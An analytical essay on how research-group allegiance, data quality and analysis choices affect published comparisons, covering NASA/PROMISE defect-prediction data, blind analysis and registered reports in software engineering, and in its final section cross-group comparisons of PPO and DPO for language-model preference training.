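Luborsky and colleagues (1999), in *The Researcher's Own Therapy Allegiances*, looked at 29 comparisons between therapies. They rated each researcher's allegiance using the researcher's writings, colleagues' ratings and a self-rating. The combined score had a correlation of 0.85 with the difference in outcome between the therapies, so it accounts statistically for 72% of the variation in that difference.

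That number is hard to trust. It comes from a small set of trials, and researchers may write enthusiastically about a therapy because it has just done well. Munder and colleagues (2013), in *Researcher Allegiance in Psychotherapy Outcome Research*, combined 30 meta-analyses and found an average correlation of about 0.26, or 7% of the variation. This is the better estimate because it draws on far more trials.

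The 7% concerns the advantage of one treatment over another, so it bears directly on which treatment performs better. It should be compared with the 6.6% for the group-by-classifier interaction, not with the larger 31% for research groups in defect prediction.

Allegiance may also result from a therapy's merit. A therapist might try two treatments for years, see that one works better, come to prefer it, and then run a fair trial in which it does better again. Across many such trials, allegiance and outcome would be correlated without any bias.

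One way to separate the explanations is to compare trials of the same two therapies by researchers whose opposite allegiances were recorded before the trials began. The merits of the therapies are roughly the same in every trial, so they can't explain the results if each side's favourite still tends to win. Even a clear result wouldn't prove that anyone had judged the evidence unfairly, because advocates may simply train therapists better in the treatment they know best, much as software researchers may tune their own classifier and leave the rival on its default settings.

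The objection about merit also applies to software. A team may have adopted its favourite algorithm because it worked best on the programs the team studies, in which case the algorithm's better results are genuine, at least for those programs.

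## What did sharing data fix, and what did it leave unsolved?

When a team publishes its data, other researchers can test the team's favourite algorithm on the same modules. Software researchers rarely had this chance before 2004, when Tim Menzies and Jelber Sayyad-Shirabad left a disappointing workshop in Chicago and decided to ask people to publish their data with their papers. Menzies (2025), in *Retrospective*, recalls that this decision led to PROMISE, an annual conference with a public repository. In 2006 another researcher, Lionel Briand, predicted that it would fail because "no one will give you data", but the repository grew to hundreds of data sets.

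NASA's Metrics Data Program collected fault reports and code measurements from the agency's software projects and released them free of charge, according to NASA's *A Predictive Approach to Eliminating Errors in Software Code*. Each of the 14 data sets is a table with one row per module, so a researcher could run a learning algorithm on it directly. PROMISE soon had copies of 13 of them. The entry for one of these, NASA's *JM1/software defect prediction* (2004), lists Menzies as the donor.

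NASA removed identifying details before sharing its data. *A Taxonomy of Data Quality Challenges in Empirical Software Engineering* (2021) mentions a research team that couldn't see the names of the projects or modules it was studying. The source code also stayed private, which later made it hard to check the tables for mistakes.

In 2007 Menzies, Greenwald and Frank published a defect prediction experiment on the NASA data, with their scripts, and invited others to beat their results. Supervisors could give the package to a new student as a first project. *Model Review* (Menzies, 2023) reports that by 2018, a fifth of the most cited recent articles in the field's leading journal used data from PROMISE's first decade.

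### What the shared data made possible

In 2008 Lessmann and others tested 22 classifiers on ten of the NASA data sets and found that 17 of the classifiers were statistically indistinguishable. Since one team ran every classifier on every data set, neither the team nor the data could explain a difference between classifiers. The result was consistent with the 2014 meta-analysis, where the choice of classifier explained only a tiny share of the variation in performance, and it persuaded many researchers not to compare classifiers on their own data.

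Shepperd and colleagues note that their meta-analysis could examine other influences on the results because many groups had used the same data. If every group had kept its data private, no two groups would have used the same data set, and the meta-analysis could not have separated the effect of the group from the effect of the data.

The drawback is that much of the evidence comes from NASA, whose data supplied 58.5% of the 600 results. The field as a whole was less concentrated, but 58 of the 208 studies in the original review (28%) still used NASA data. *A systematic mapping study on cross-project defect prediction* (2017) found that research on cross-project prediction, which trains a classifier on some programs and tests it on another, relied on nine public data collections.

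A popular data set also limits the questions that researchers ask. *On The Effectiveness of One-Class Support Vector Machine* (2022) points out that the NASA data contain only one version of each program, so researchers cannot use them to test whether a classifier trained on one release finds the faults in the next, which is what a software company would want to know.

### Errors that spread with the data

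In *The misuse of the NASA metrics data program data sets*, Gray, Bowes and colleagues (2011) cleaned 13 of the NASA data sets, which removed between 6% and 90% of the recorded values in each. They warned that most experiments on these data may have reached wrong conclusions, mainly because of repeated records.

Shepperd, Song and colleagues (2012), in *Data Quality*, then compared NASA's own files with the PROMISE copies. No two versions were identical. The table gives some of their counts, where a repeated record is one that matches another in every column, including the fault label:

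| Data set | Records, NASA | Records, PROMISE | Repeated, NASA | Repeated, PROMISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CM1 | 505 | 498 | 26 | 94 |
| JM1 | 10,878 | 10,885 | 2,628 | 2,628 |
| PC2 | 5,589 | 5,589 | 984 | 4,621 |
| MC1 | 9,466 | 9,466 | 7,972 | 7,972 |
| PC5 | 17,186 | 17,186 | 15,730 | 15,730 |

Two teams could both report results on "PC2" even though 18% of the records were repeats in one team's file and 83% were repeats in the other's, the PROMISE copy. That copy has fewer columns, which may be why more of its rows look the same.

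Repeated records are a problem for cross-validation. In the common ten-part version, a researcher splits the modules at random into ten parts and predicts each part from the other nine. If a module has one exact copy, there is a 90% chance that the copy is in a different part, so the classifier can learn the right answer from it. In PC5, 92% of the modules have at least one copy, so at least 82% of the test modules should have a copy in the training data. A program that merely memorised its training data would score well.

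Other records are impossible. Some list a module with 1.1 lines of code, and others list a module with no executable code but many branches. MC1 has 4,841 records with implausible values, about half the total. Copying seems to have introduced some errors, since the PROMISE versions of CM1, JM1 and KC1 each have one implausible record that NASA's versions lack. Shepperd and colleagues found it striking that hardly anyone had commented on the value of 1.1 lines, even though it is in the very first cell of some files.

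Researchers disagree about whether to delete the repeats. Two short functions can easily have the same size and complexity, and a company predicting faults in its own software would encounter such repeats too. Shepperd and colleagues therefore think the right treatment depends on the purpose of the experiment, and they published two cleaned versions, one with the repeats and one without. This is sensible, but teams now have at least four versions of some data sets to choose from.

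The cleaning also missed some errors. *The Jinx on the NASA Software Defect Data Sets* (Petrić, Bowes and colleagues, 2016) checked whether each module's blank, comment and code lines add up to its total length, allowing for a difference of one line. In the cleaned version that keeps duplicate records, the sums were wrong for 62% of the records in MC1, 80% in PC4 and 91% in PC5. Deleting these records would leave MC1 and PC4 with no faulty modules. Wrong line counts might do little harm to the predictions, but without the source code nobody can find out what caused them.

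Other shared data sets have mistakes too. *An empirical study of public data quality problems* (2018) found repeated records in 52 data sets from a popular open-source collection, and contradictory records in 28. In *coc81* (2006), a shared data set for effort estimation, two values for one project were wrong for almost four years. The public change log records the correction, but not which papers had already used the wrong values.

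### Do classifiers differ more on cleaner data?

*Revisiting the Impact of Classification Techniques* (Ghotra, McIntosh and Hassan, 2015) repeated the 2008 comparison with 31 classifiers, many of them combinations of simpler ones. It used the original NASA data, then the cleaned version without repeats, and then data on ten open-source programs from PROMISE.

They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC). Within each program, they used a statistical test to sort the classifiers into significantly different ranks, then applied the same test to those ranks across all the programs. Ranking within each program matters because some programs are much harder than others. On the original data, many of the best classifiers for JM1 scored lower than some of the worst for PC4.

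| Data | Programs | Distinct groups | Classifiers per group, best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original NASA | 10 | 2 | 24, 7 |
| Cleaned NASA | 9 | 4 | 10, 12, 4, 5 |
| Open source | 10 | 4 | 10, 9, 8, 4 |

The classifiers separated more clearly on the cleaned data. The ranking was also fairly stable, as nine of the ten classifiers in the top group on the cleaned NASA data were in the top group on the open-source programs. Most of the nine use logistic regression, by itself or inside a decision tree.

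It is less certain that the cleaning caused the change. Cleaning removed every record from the tenth NASA data set and shrank the others, one of them from 5,589 records to 722. Ghotra and colleagues also found four groups in the open-source data, which they didn't clean, although the data for at least two of those programs contain repeated or contradictory records. Perhaps a few bad records do little harm and the NASA data had too many. The test could detect differences between the four groups, but those differences may not be large.

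Still, the result suggests that the classifier's 1% share in 2014 was too low, for two reasons. First, most of the 600 results came from NASA data, and the 42 papers appeared before anyone had published the cleaned versions. Second, the 2014 study put all decision trees into one family, but the 2015 comparison on cleaned data placed trees containing logistic regression in the top group and a standard kind of decision tree in the third.

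Menzies doubts that data quality matters much. He describes an experiment in which adding more and more errors of the kinds Shepperd and colleagues had found did not make the resulting classifiers perform any worse. This is compatible with the 2015 result, because errors could leave the average score unchanged and still make it harder to tell a good classifier from a mediocre one.

### Sharing the code as well

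Cross-project defect prediction had the same problem as the rest of the field. Around 50 publications used different data, measures and test procedures, so nobody could say which method was best. In *A Comparative Study to Benchmark Cross-project Defect Prediction Approaches*, Herbold, Trautsch and Grabowski (2017) programmed 24 of the methods themselves, ran them all on 85 software products from five data collections, and published the code and raw results.

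The original papers often left out details that Herbold and colleagues needed to reimplement the methods. One paper weighted its predictors by "goodness of fit" without defining it, so Herbold and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient. Another didn't make clear whether to take logarithms before or after selecting the training modules. The top-ranked method, published by Camargo Cruz and Ochimizu in 2009, rescales the data to make programs more comparable. Herbold and colleagues had to change its reference point because the original used a single training program and the benchmark used several. Another team might have made different choices and got a different ranking.

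Yuming Zhou of Nanjing University soon found a mistake in the analysis. He noticed that one method had a higher average score than another but a lower rank, and he confirmed the scores from the published raw data. *Correction of "A Comparative Study to Benchmark Cross-project Defect Prediction Approaches"* (2017), by the same three researchers, explains that they had mistaken the scaled differences between ranks returned by a statistical package for the average ranks.

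Camargo Cruz and Ochimizu's method still ranked first after the correction, but many of the rankings below it changed. Only six of the published methods beat a simple baseline that trains on all the other programs without adjustment, and 17 did worse.

The correction may also contain an error. It treats neighbouring methods as different if their average ranks, on a scale from 1 to 135, are more than about 1.26 apart. But its formula for this threshold gives roughly 30 when applied to 135 combinations of method and classifier on 62 data sets. Unless 1.26 is a misprint, the new ranking separates many methods that don't differ significantly. Using the larger threshold wouldn't change the order of the average ranks, but it would remove much of the ranking's apparent precision.

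Zhou could find the first error quickly only because the raw results were public. Shared code also makes follow-up work easier. *Benchmarking cross-project defect prediction approaches with costs metrics* (Herbold, 2018) compared 26 methods by the cost of acting on their predictions, which few of the original papers had considered.

### The same data, but different experiments

Two teams that download the same file can still prepare it differently. *Data Quality* lists four experiments on NASA data published in the field's leading journal between 2007 and 2011. None reported removing repeated records, and only one reported dealing with contradictory ones. Shepperd and Song, who wrote this criticism with two colleagues, had also co-authored one of the four.

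Such details can change a ranking. Keung and others combined nine learning methods with ten ways of preparing the data and ranked the 90 effort estimators this produced. One method, which copies the effort of the most similar past project, ranked 11th when they first took logarithms of the numbers, but 69th when they sorted the numbers into three bins instead. A team that tried only one kind of preparation could report that the method was strong or weak, depending on which kind it chose.

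Studies differ just as much in whether they tune their classifiers. Li, Lessmann and Baesens (2019) tabulated 40 earlier studies in *Evaluating software defect prediction performance*. Only 15 had tuned their classifiers, and 17 had considered data quality.

In their own experiment, Li and colleagues updated the 2008 benchmark with newer classifiers and data from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They also added a second performance measure, because AUC in effect weights mistakes differently for each classifier. Which classifiers looked good depended on the measure, the statistical test and the software project, and they concluded that it is difficult to name a best one. This variation all arose within a single team, so shared data alone would not have removed it.

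Sharing data has therefore dealt with one source of disagreement, the use of different software to test each group's methods. Each team still decides how to tune its methods, prepare the data and report the results. These choices may matter a good deal, since the research group still accounted for 21% of the variation among the NASA results in the 2014 sample. Part of that 21% may, however, reflect which NASA data sets each group chose.

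Sharing data let Gray, Shepperd, Petrić and Zhou each find mistakes that they could not have found in private data. Herbold's benchmark also shows that researchers can use a common set-up to identify published methods that fail to beat a simple baseline. The evidence that cleaning the data makes rankings clearer is weaker, because it comes from one comparison in which other things also changed.

Other proposals would make it easier to find out why two studies disagree. Shepperd and colleagues recommend that researchers state where their data came from and describe every step of preparation. They also suggest that repositories give each data set a traffic-light rating for quality. But nobody seems to have measured whether groups that follow these proposals get more similar results.

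### Shared defect data in 2025 and 2026

The NASA and PROMISE data are still available, though not always where researchers first found them. Shepperd, Song and colleagues (2018), in *NASA MDP Software Defects Data Sets*, moved the cleaned NASA files to a public archive because the previous site was gone. The PROMISE collection is now part of Menzies, Krishna and Pryor's *The SEACRAFT Repository of Empirical Software Engineering Data* (2017), on an archive that offers free long-term storage. However, some of the data from the 1997 study of estimation by analogy have disappeared.

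The availability of old shared data has become part of the problem. Menzies complained in 2025 that he still had to review papers that relied entirely on data from 1981, 1988 or 2004. As an editor of *Automated Software Engineering*, he introduced a rule that the journal rejects, without review, papers based on the NASA data he had collected in 2005. He calls the PROMISE repository "somewhat inactive". But researchers still use ready-made tables of metrics, as the 2026 comparison by Peng and colleagues shows.

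Gema Rodríguez-Pérez, who helps run the PROMISE conference, told Menzies that nearly all software engineering papers are now expected to come with their data and code. Newer data are also plentiful, including one collection of more than 1,100 GitHub projects.

Herbold warns that newer data aren't necessarily better. Many researchers now use automatic tools to extract their data from public code, and few people check the results. The tools often rely on rules of thumb to decide which changes fixed a fault. If each group builds its own data set this way, group and data will overlap again, as they did in the 2014 sample, and the groups will share even fewer data sets than they did then.

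## Do blind analysis, joint studies and registration reduce the effect?

Nobody seems to have measured whether any of these practices brings the results of different research groups closer together. In their 2017 reply, Shepperd and colleagues repeated their 2014 advice to use blind analysis, joint studies and better reporting, but wrote only that such steps "might" reduce the variation. Software researchers have since tried several of these steps. The trials can't settle the question, but they help show which differences between groups each practice could remove.

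### Four predictors with their names hidden

In *Using Blind Analysis for Software Engineering Experiments*, Sigweni and Shepperd (2015) examined whether blind analysis is practical in software engineering, where they knew of no earlier use. Sigweni had invented a version of estimation by analogy that gives each project attribute its own weight. He compared it with a version that only keeps or drops each attribute, plain analogy that weights all attributes equally, and a baseline that predicts the average effort for every project.

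The two researchers divided the work like this:

1. Sigweni chose the four methods. Shepperd chose the data without knowing what the methods were, in case some data favoured one of them. He picked a Finnish data set of 407 projects, from which Sigweni removed two with a recorded effort of zero.
2. Sigweni predicted the effort of each project from the other 404, using all four methods, and calculated the absolute errors.
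3. He relabelled the methods PS1 to PS4 and sent Shepperd the errors. He kept back the predictions, because a column with the same prediction for every project would have given away the baseline.
4. Shepperd calculated averages, confidence intervals and effect sizes, and then tested all six pairs of methods for significant differences.
5. Once the analysis was finished, Sigweni revealed the names.

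| Method | Mean absolute error | Median absolute error | Standardised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own weight for each attribute (new) | 1,912 | 702 | 62% |
| Keep or drop each attribute | 2,147 | 761 | 57% |
| Plain analogy | 2,646 | 1,173 | 47% |
| Average effort | 4,439 | 3,580 | 11% |

The new method had the smallest errors, but when Shepperd compared medians, it didn't differ significantly from the next-best method (p = 0.954). When the two researchers dropped the highest and lowest 20% of values and averaged the rest, the new method was significantly better, with p close to zero.

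Ties probably explain the reversal. Depending on the pair, the two methods had identical errors on 114 to 168 of the 405 projects. Suppose the new method's error minus its rival's is −200, −100, 0, 0 and 10 on five projects. The median is 0, so the methods look equal. Dropping the lowest and highest values and averaging the other three gives −33, which favours the new method. Statisticians use both procedures, and neither is a mistake. Even the statistically significant difference was small, about 65 on projects whose effort averaged about 5,000.

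Besides the amount of trimming, Sigweni and Shepperd list five other choices Shepperd had to make: the kind of trimming, whether to use one-sided or two-sided tests, how to correct for running several tests, which test to use, and whether to take the median of the differences or the difference of the medians. With only two options for each of these six choices, there would be 64 possible analyses.

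### What hiding the names can and can't change

An analyst who knows the methods' names and wants the new one to win can try both tests and report the trimmed one, which would be easy to defend. If the names are hidden, the analyst can still try both tests but doesn't know which result favors the new method.

Choosing what to analyse or report after seeing the results seems to be common. *Researcher Bias in Software Engineering Experiments* (Romano, Fucci and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey of software researchers by Jørgensen and others. Of the respondents, 69% had at some time tried several measures or tests and reported only those with the strongest results, and 55% had set or changed their rules for excluding data after seeing the effect on the results.

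Hiding the methods' names removes the bias from these choices but leaves the variation. If group A likes method X, group B likes method Y, and two defensible tests favour different methods on the same scores, each group can always report a win for its own method when it sees the names. If neither group sees them and each picks a test at random, they will still disagree half the time, but their choices no longer favour their own methods, so the errors should cancel over many studies. The errors won't cancel if each group habitually uses the same test, which is a more realistic assumption. Shepperd, for example, chose medians mainly because that was common practice.

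The blinding in 2015 was probably imperfect. Earlier studies had nearly always found that selecting attributes improves on plain analogy, so the method with by far the largest errors was almost certainly the baseline, and an informed analyst could guess most of the order from the errors alone. Sigweni and Shepperd also worked in the same department and had already written a review of attribute weighting together.

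A bigger limitation is that much of the group effect arises before anyone runs a significance test. Blinding the later analysis would not have changed any of the 600 MCC values in the 2014 study, though it might have changed which ones the researchers published. If a team tunes only its own classifier, the results given to the blinded analyst already include the rival's poor score. In the 2015 procedure, Shepperd chose the data without knowing the methods, which protected that early decision, but Sigweni still ran all four methods, including his own.

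Sigweni and Shepperd acknowledge that their single experiment can prove little, since it had "no control and n = 1". Nobody knows which test Shepperd would have chosen with the names visible. Their case for making blind analysis routine therefore rests on argument rather than experimental evidence. The argument is good, but it applies more to judgments about significance than to the scores in the 2014 meta-analysis.

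Romano and colleagues interviewed nine experienced experimenters, who saw similar limits. One thought bias also enters when researchers set up and run an experiment. Another doubted that blinding would work within a single group, where a student and supervisor both know what is going on and the hidden names become an "open secret". A third said conference committees won't require blinding until somebody shows that it works, and wanted pilot studies of how it changes results. One such study could give many analysts the same scores, hide the names from half of them, and compare how far each half's verdicts favour the analysts' preferred methods.

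The interviewees also suggested other remedies. One already had two researchers analyse every data set separately, check each other's scripts, and then compare conclusions. That could catch mistakes that blinding would miss. *On researcher bias in Software Engineering experiments*, by Romano, Scanniello and colleagues (2021), reports that a survey of 51 experts mostly confirmed the interview findings. These are informed opinions about what should work, and some of the researchers who collected them had already used blind analysis.

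### Splitting one experiment between four sites

Fucci, Scanniello and colleagues used blind analysis in a 2016 study of test-driven development, where a programmer writes the test for a piece of code before the code itself. An earlier experiment with 58 students at the University of Oulu in Finland had found no significant advantage over writing the tests afterwards. *An External Replication on the Effects of Test-driven Development* repeated that experiment with 21 graduate students at the University of Basilicata in Italy.

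The Oulu researchers supplied the protocol and the Italian researchers ran the sessions. A researcher in Madrid, who didn't know the aim or the hypotheses, measured the students' programs. Sigweni and Shepperd then analysed the data in London, with neutral labels in place of the names of the methods, tasks and measures. This handles the "open secret" problem better than the 2015 experiment did, and it blinds the measurement as well as the analysis.

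The analysts again found no significant difference, with p-values of 1.00 for the number of tests written and 0.82 for both code quality and productivity. (The paper's abstract gives 0.27 for the number of tests, which seems to come from a different analysis in the same paper. Blinding doesn't prevent slips of that kind.)

The two sites therefore agreed, but this is weak evidence that blinding or shared work made them agree. Only 20 students produced usable results. For productivity, the 95% interval for the effect runs from −0.22 to 0.47 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the study could easily have missed a sizeable difference. The sites also shared a protocol and training materials, and three of the Oulu researchers co-authored the replication. Nobody ran an unblinded version for comparison.

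Each student did two tasks, one with each method. In an unplanned analysis, the London analysts found that the difference between the methods depended strongly on which method came first (p below 0.01 on all three measures). Fucci and colleagues suggest that test-driven development may suit one task but not the other.

A simpler explanation is that one task was easier. Every student programmed a Mars rover in the first session and a bowling scorekeeper a week later. Suppose everyone scores 20 points more on bowling, whatever the method. Students who used test-driven development on the rover would then seem to do 20 points worse with it, and students who used it on bowling would seem to do 20 points better. The order would appear to matter even if the methods were equally good. If each task suited a different method, the two groups should differ in their total scores over both tasks, and they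 didn't differ significantly (p = 0.27 or higher). A test with only 20 students can't rule out the explanation that Fucci and colleagues prefer, but the data don't support it.

### Letting each team run the method it knows best

Shepperd and colleagues recommend joint studies in which each group runs the techniques it knows best, so that inexpert use doesn't weaken any method's results. Nobody seems to have tested this design in defect prediction.

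The argument for it is sound as far as it goes, but the design can bring back the problem of the main group effect. In this invented example, methods X and Y are equally good. Expertise in a method adds 0.10 to its MCC, and team A prepares its data in a way that adds another 0.10 to everything it runs:

| | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| Team A, expert in X | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Team B, expert in Y | 0.40 | 0.50 |

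Working alone, team A would find that X beats Y by 0.10, and team B would find that Y beats X by 0.10. If each team runs only the method it knows best, X scores 0.60 and Y scores 0.50. Both methods are then run with comparable expertise, but X's score also includes the benefit of team A's better data preparation. That benefit cancelled out when a single team ran both methods.

If both teams run both methods, each method averages 0.50, which is correct. The full table also shows that the teams disagree, which neither team could discover alone. This takes twice as much work. With less work, the teams could agree on the data, how to prepare it and the performance measure, and then each tune only its own method. However, one team may still have more skill or computing time.

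In *How Reliable Are Systematic Reviews in Empirical Software Engineering?* (2010), MacDonell, Shepperd, Kitchenham and Mendes compared two independent literature reviews of whether a company's own past projects give better effort estimates than data from other companies. The review teams worked in different ways but reached similar answers. MacDonell and colleagues concluded that researchers with similar experience can agree when a question is well defined.

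This is encouraging, but it is a single pair of reviews, and the reviewers themselves judged how well they agreed. Both teams summarised experiments that others had run, so their agreement suggests that reviewing the literature needn't add much variation. It doesn't show that two teams would agree if each ran the experiments itself, or that following a review procedure made these two agree more than they otherwise would have.

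### Reporting more of what was done

Better reporting can't make two groups' scores more alike, but it can help readers find out why they differ. If one team reports removing repeated modules and another reports keeping them, readers have a possible explanation.

Guidelines for describing experiments have existed for years, but Bett, Baldassare and colleagues (2026) think the descriptions still lack rigour. Their paper, *Towards an OSF-based Registered Report Template for Software Engineering Controlled Experiments*, lists 37 items from one set of guidelines, by Jedlitschka and others. The items include the planned analysis, any departures from the plan, and whether and why the researchers left out any data. Bett and colleagues compared the guidelines with the study-plan templates on the Open Science Framework, a website where researchers register studies, and found that no template covers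 all the items.

The guidelines seem to be written mainly for experiments with people. None of the 37 items covers how the researchers tuned each method, which is one of the first things a reader would want to know about a comparison of classifiers. It is not yet known whether groups that follow such guidelines get more consistent results.

### Accepting a study before the results exist

In a registered report, reviewers judge a study's plan before anyone knows the outcome. *Registered reports in software engineering* (Ernst and Baldassarre, 2023) describes the process. The researchers first submit about five or six pages on their question, variables, methods and analysis. If the reviewers accept the plan in principle, a journal commits to publishing the study whether or not it finds an effect. The researchers must follow the plan or justify each departure from it, and the journal can still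 ask for revisions.

A registered plan can settle decisions that blind analysis leaves open, such as which data to use, how to measure performance and how much to tune each method, before the team has seen a score. Registration also gives the team much less reason to leave a disappointing result unpublished.

The Mining Software Repositories conference (MSR) was the first in the field to introduce registered reports, in 2020. The journal Empirical Software Engineering has been working with conferences on the idea since 2019, according to its *Registered Reports*. Ernst and Baldassarre's table, which covers three conferences up to 2022 and may be incomplete, lists only 31 plans accepted in principle. Of these, 16 had led to a submitted paper and six to a published one. Some researchers had recruited fewer participants than planned or changed how they measured something like productivity. The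 reviewers then either accepted the reasons or put the paper through ordinary review.

At MSR in 2020, all 25 authors and reviewers who answered a survey said they would submit to a registered reports track again. This shows that the format is popular with people who tried it, but the survey didn't measure whether it improves results. In a November 2022 talk, *Registered Reports in Computer Science*, Ernst described the format's effectiveness in software engineering as "not yet studied", and no later measurement seems to have appeared. Evidence from other fields suggests that registered reports find no effect more often than other papers do. Less selective publication could explain this, but researchers may also choose the format when they doubt they will find anything.

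More null results wouldn't necessarily mean that groups agree more, because a registered plan binds only the group that wrote it. If one group registers an experiment on NASA data and another registers one on Eclipse data, both can follow their plans and still get different scores. Registration also protects less when the data are old and public, because a team may have tried its method on them before writing the plan.

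A more basic problem is that a study comparing a new method with an old one may not qualify for acceptance in principle. ICSME, a conference on software maintenance and evolution, offers it only to studies that test a fixed hypothesis, according to its 2026 *Call for Registrations*. The organisers classify studies that propose a new automated approach as exploratory, because nobody can yet know whether the approach beats a traditional one. These studies can get only a weaker "continuity acceptance", with follow-up checks after the experiment. For 2027, MSR plans to give continuity acceptances only in exceptional cases, and the authors will then have to submit the finished study to the journal's regular track.

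The rule is understandable, since a new method often changes while its inventors work on it. But it means that the studies where a team has most reason to favour its own method don't get full protection. A team comparing existing classifiers could still register a fixed hypothesis and qualify.

Massacci and Mbaka (2026), in *On the Abolition of the "ICSE Paper"*, propose a larger change at the field's main conferences. One paper would present a new idea and a detailed plan for testing it. The following year, anyone, not just the inventors, could carry out the plan and publish the results in a shorter paper. They predict that most ideas will fail to meet expectations when somebody else tests them.

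If several teams followed the same plan, readers could see whether they ranked the methods in the same order. No other practice discussed here would provide that information routinely. But the proposal would let each team choose its own test software within the plan's criteria, so differences between groups would again be hard to separate from differences between datasets unless some of the teams used the same data.

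## Do comparisons of alignment techniques depend on who runs them?

Nobody seems to have measured what share of the variation in results across alignment papers is associated with the research group. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) comes closest, comparing how much different choices changed a language model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Changing the model's size moved the score by about 50 percentage points, changing the broad type of training by about 10, and changing the exact formula that the training minimises by about 1. One researcher did all the roughly 240 training runs with the same code, so they can't show how much another group's results would have differed.

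The evidence below is therefore indirect. It comes from three areas where several groups tested the same techniques, so we can at least see whether they agreed. These areas may not be typical, because researchers tend to repeat experiments whose results they already doubt. Repeats probably fail more often here than they would for a random sample of alignment results.

### Two ways to train on preferences

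Developers usually train a language model first to predict text, then to imitate good example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and finally to produce the kind of answer people prefer. They choose between two techniques for this last stage.

The older one is reinforcement learning from human feedback, often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). People, or an AI model standing in for them, choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns from these choices to give better answers higher scores. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the language model in small steps to make high-scoring answers more likely. Pushed too far, this produces odd answers that the reward model overrates, so the objective includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, called the reference:

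$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the answers of the model $\pi$ have moved from those of the reference, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that for the model that best meets this objective, the reward equals $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one subtracts one answer's reward from another's. Developers can therefore train the language model directly on the pairs by minimising

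$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. At the start the model is identical to its reference, so both logarithms are zero and the implied chance that people prefer $y_w$ is 50%. Training raises that chance by making $y_w$ more likely relative to $y_l$. In this original form the pairs are fixed in advance, so the model doesn't write any answers during training.

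### How PPO and DPO changed places

Rafailov and colleagues tested their method, DPO, on summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4, acting as judge, chose DPO's summaries over human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's about 57% of the time. When people compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summary 58% of the time. Uneven tuning doesn't obviously explain this lead, because the team hardly tuned DPO. But for a second task, dialogue, the team tried a PPO model that somebody else had published and couldn't find any prompt or setting at which it beat a base model without such training, so they compared DPO with a different method.

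Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, did get PPO to work on the same dialogue data, and it beat DPO. On programming problems the result depended on how they set PPO up. The table gives the share of introductory problems that a model with 34 billion parameters solved within five attempts, with each change to PPO added to the ones above it:

| Training | Problems solved |
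|---|---|
| Starting model | 38.6% |
| PPO, basic version | 18.0% |
| + rescaled reward signal | 38.1% |
| + larger batches | 42.3% |
| + slowly updated reference model | 44.4% |
| DPO, repeated with new answers | 34.2% |

A team that stopped at the basic version of PPO would have found DPO ahead by 16 points, but with all three changes PPO is ahead by 10. Tuning produced the same kind of reversal among defect classifiers. On the dialogue data, though, even the basic version of PPO scored higher than DPO.

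DPO's results also depended heavily on the starting model and the data. In a test of safe behaviour, DPO produced safe answers 55% of the time when it started from a model trained on general instructions. First training that model on safe answers raised the figure to 72%, and also removing pairs in which both answers were equally safe or unsafe raised it to 96%. PPO reached 99.5% without either step.

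Xu and colleagues explain this with a small example. Suppose the data contain a single comparison, in which people preferred answer 1 to answer 2. DPO's loss is at its minimum whenever the model never gives answer 2, however it divides the remaining probability between answer 1 and an unrated answer 3. A model trained with DPO can therefore end up giving answer 3 most of the time. PPO's penalty prevents this if the reference model never gives answer 3.

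Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, isolated the method more carefully. They trained one starting model, with 13 billion parameters, using both methods on the same five sets of preference data. The scores are averages over several skills, including reasoning, coding and safety:

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
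| Anthropic conversations | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO is ahead on all five data sets, by 0.7 points on average. In an analysis of variance on these ten numbers, the preference data accounts for 96% of the variation, the method for under 3%, and the interaction between them for about 1%. As in the earlier invented example, a method's share can be tiny even when its ranking is consistent. The 96% shouldn't be taken as typical, because the five data sets vary a lot in quality.

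Which method does better also depends on the skill tested, which the averages don't show. PPO leads by 2.9 points in coding, but DPO leads by 2.5 points in truthfulness. A team that tested only truthfulness would have preferred DPO on four of the five data sets.

The order changed again when DPO did better than PPO in a 2025 study. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 algorithms in over 3,500 training runs, measuring how often each trained model's answers beat those of the starting model. Across two tasks and two AI judges, models trained with DPO beat the starting model 62–69% of the time, and those trained with PPO did so 54–59% of the time.

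Every algorithm had the same tuning budget of three values for each of three settings. For PPO, these were the learning rate, the weight of the penalty and the randomness of the sampled answers. They didn't include any of the three changes that had raised PPO's poor results in the programming experiment, so PPO may still have been further from its best performance than DPO was from its own. The version of DPO in this comparison also collected new preferences during training, which the original doesn't do. Ivison and colleagues had suggested that DPO may have lost to PPO partly because it relies on fixed data.

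Personal allegiance is a less likely explanation. Spangher had co-written the paper that introduced direct reward optimisation, one of the 17 algorithms, but it finished in the middle with win rates of 52–61%.

Three of these teams used the same collection of conversations from Anthropic, in which people had marked the better of two replies:

| Team | Starting model | Score | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
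| Xu and colleagues | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Rating by a separate reward model | 0.611 | 0.718 |
| Ivison and colleagues | Tülu 2, 13 billion | Average over several skills | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Spangher and colleagues | Gemma, 2 billion | Wins over the starting model | 67% | 57% |

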